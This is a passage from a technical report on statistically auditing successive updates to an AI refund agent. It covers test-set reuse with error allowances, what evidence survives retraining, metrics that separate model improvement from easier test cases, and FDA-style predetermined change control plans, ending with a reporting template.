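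1. The developer submits a modified model. The program tests it on hidden data and releases one bit of information, "approved" or "not approved".
2. Because each later modification can depend on the earlier answers, fifteen tests produce a tree of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 modifications that the developer might have submitted.
3. The developer divides the error allowance among the branches before testing starts. An equal split of a 10% allowance would leave only 0.0003% for each, so likely branches should get more.
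4. When the program approves a modification, it passes that modification's share of the allowance to the tests that follow.

The fourth step is sound, though it seems too generous, because the allowance limits the chance of making at least one wrong approval. A correct approval uses up none of the allowance. After one wrong approval, that event has already happened, so further wrong approvals don't count against the limit.

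Suppose the refund shop fixes five updates in advance and splits a 5% allowance equally, so each update gets 1%. To support an error rate below 1%, the first update needs 459 clean cases. If it passes, its 1% carries over to the second, which can then use 2% and needs 390. If that passes too, the third can use 3% and needs 349. If the first update fails, its 1% does not carry over, and the second needs 459.

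Feng and colleagues also developed two refinements that use the similarity between successive models. The first accounts for the correlation between modifications that fail in a row. The second requires the developer to write down in advance how the model would be updated if nobody looked at the test results. The more closely the real updates follow that plan, the less the method has to correct for the developer's reactions.

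In the first simulation, the original model was already the best possible, so none of the 50 modifications was acceptable. The simulated developer tried to fit the modifications to a test set of 100 cases. A naive procedure that allowed a 10% chance of wrong approval on each test approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. On average, its results indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02 when it had fallen by 0.025. All the corrected procedures kept the overall chance of a wrong approval to 10%.

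The second simulation measured how many good updates each procedure approved. The developer retrained a model on a growing stream of data and could test it up to 15 times on 800 cases. A standard correction without recycling approved an average of two updates. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and the two refinements raised it to 5 and 5.5. The final approved model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with the standard correction. The procedures ranked in the same order, but with smaller differences, in a test on predicting dangerously low blood pressure from intensive-care records.

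The refund shop could use this method if its engineers accept a bare "approved" or "not approved". Feng and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want more detail, which would add branches to the tree.

### Fresh test sets and reused ones

Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, calculated how many test cases different arrangements require. Their system, ease.ml/meter, lets developers study the validation set freely but encrypts the test set so that only its labellers can open it. After each new version, developers see one of five signals showing roughly how far apart the validation and test scores are. After the planned number of versions, the labellers supply a new test set and developers can have the old one.

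The table gives the number of cases needed to measure ten versions with 99% confidence that every measurement is accurate to within one percentage point. The third row follows from their formula.

| Arrangement | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| A fresh test set for each version | 380,000 |
| One test set, with one of five signals after each version | 108,000 |
| One test set, with a signal showing only the worst gap so far | about 67,000 |
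| One test set, if no result influenced a later version | 38,000 |

Reusing the same set of cases with limited feedback requires less than a third as many cases as using a fresh set each time. The 38,000 figure is unrealistic because developers normally react to results.

All four figures are far above the 299 cases for a clean audit because they guarantee that the measured error rate is within one point of the true rate, above or below, for all ten versions and whatever the true rates are. Accepting a margin of two points would cut each figure to a quarter. A shop that only needs to know whether one version's error rate is below a limit should use a test designed for that.

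### What evidence survives an update

An audit result applies only to the version of the agent that was audited. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* defines an agent's configuration as its model, prompts, memory, tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the rules that constrain the agent. Changing any of these can change the agent's error rate. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing agent whose false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 78% on one benchmark when its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

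An update can also change how well the evaluator works, because the new version may write in a style that the evaluator judges differently. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore compares the everyday evaluator with a more reliable reference procedure again for each version, using separate cases. The refund shop's reviewers need the same check, because their 58% sensitivity did not carry over to the retrained agent.

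Some evidence carries over after retraining. The judges' answers remain usable if the policy hasn't changed and the engineers haven't seen the answers, although running a new version on the same cases counts as another use. Tests of fixed limits also remain valid if the software that enforces the limits is unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for systems that can follow only a fixed set of analysis paths. If the combined error rate of all the paths is acceptable, developers don't need new simulations when they replace the language model that chooses among the paths.

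Part of an old error bound can carry over too, if the new version rarely acts differently:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases in which the two versions' proposals differ.

Suppose the upper 95% bound on the old version's error rate is 1%. The custodian runs both versions on 10,000 fresh requests and finds that their proposals differ on 40. This comparison needs no judges. The upper 95% bound on the share that differ is about 0.52%, so the new version's error rate is at most about 1.5%, with at least 90% joint confidence. If judges then examine the 40 cases and find ten new mistakes, the upper bound on the increase in the error rate falls to about 0.17 percentage points.

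Small losses can accumulate over many updates. If the shop lets each version be up to half a point worse than the last, the agent could be five points worse after ten updates without any update failing. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* guards against this by comparing an agent's protected abilities with a fixed reference version, not just with the latest one. FDA likewise asked in its December 2024 guidance for comparisons with both the original device and the last modified version.

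### Separating a better agent from easier cases

When the shop replaces its audit cases along with the agent, a higher score may mean only that the new cases are easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measures to separate these effects. All three come from researchers at FDA. Let S(M | D) be the score of model M on test data D:

- *Learning* = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data).
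- *Potential* = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data).
- *Retention* = a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets, with less weight on older ones.

The change in the reported score equals learning minus potential. Suppose one version of the refund agent is right on 92% of January's audit cases, and the next version is right on 96% of March's. The custodian runs the old version on the March cases, and it scores 95%. Learning is then 1 point (96 − 95) and potential is −3 points (92 − 95), so three of the four points of apparent improvement came from easier requests. If the new version scores 92.5% on January's cases, retention is 92.5%, and the shop should expect many more errors when the next Christmas returns arrive.

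Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on chest X-rays while gradually changing the mix of patients and equipment, with 25 repetitions. In one experiment, they updated only the model's final layer. Performance fell over four updates, while retention stayed fairly stable and learning was always below potential. The model was therefore failing to adapt to the new images rather than forgetting the old ones. In an experiment with two changes of population, the best overall score came at the step with the lowest potential, which suggests that the score was due more to easier images than to a better model.

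The measures need old versions that still run and old test cases that the new version hasn't trained on. The refund shop's blind judging also helps, because judges write down the right answer instead of accepting or rejecting a proposal, and the custodian can score any version against that answer.

### Plans agreed before the changes

Medical regulators have a formal procedure for plans fixed in advance. In the United States, a company can include a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) when it applies to market an AI device. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without applying again. FDA's current guidance, issued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices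 in general.

Under the December 2024 version, the company sets acceptance criteria and statistical tests in advance. If a change fails them and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not make the change. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible when a file was corrupted, but the refund shop could use this exception to explain failures away, so it should count a second test as another attempt.

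FDA also asks whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur on the same cases. This question matters for a refund agent that learned from its reviewers, because the agent and the reviewers may both miss the torn jacket.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software warns of a patient's sudden decline, and the plan lets the company retrain it to reduce false alarms. If the retrained software also turns out to predict a decline before it begins, the company can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan included no test for it. A refund agent that unexpectedly does well on furniture returns would also need a separate promotion for them.

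An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, followed this procedure. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on a locked test set with no patients from the training data and checked that it performed no worse than before in subgroups.

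Few companies use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Under a similar exception in the EU's AI Act, a change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider defined it in the first one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

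For the refund agent, a plan could cover monthly retraining on new corrections but exclude new products, higher payment limits and a different underlying model. It would also set the audit size, the error limit and the number of attempts.

### A template for reporting a promotion

The example below is for a later, better version of the refund agent. The shop's plan allows five attempts and splits a 5% error allowance equally among them.

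| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version and proposed role | Version 7, with weights, instructions and memory frozen on 1 May; refunds up to $100, to the original card only |
| Audit cases | 1,000 random cases from May and June; 6 errors found |
| Past uses of these cases | None |
| Reviewers | Two judges who saw no proposals and wrote no training corrections |
| Reviewer sensitivity | The judges caught 57 of 60 known errors (95%; lower bound 83%) |
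| Upper bound on the true error rate | 1.9%, with 99% confidence; the limit is 2% |
| Earlier failed attempts | Two, versions 5 and 6 |

The upper bound on the agent's error rate combines two limits, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The first, based on six errors found in 1,000 cases, is that the rate of detected errors is below about 1.6%. The second is that reviewers catch at least 83% of errors. Dividing 1.6% by 83% gives 1.9%. This assumes that the 60 known errors were as hard to catch as the agent's own. If the shop had left out the two failed versions and treated this one as its first and only attempt, it could have reported a smaller upper bound from the same six errors.
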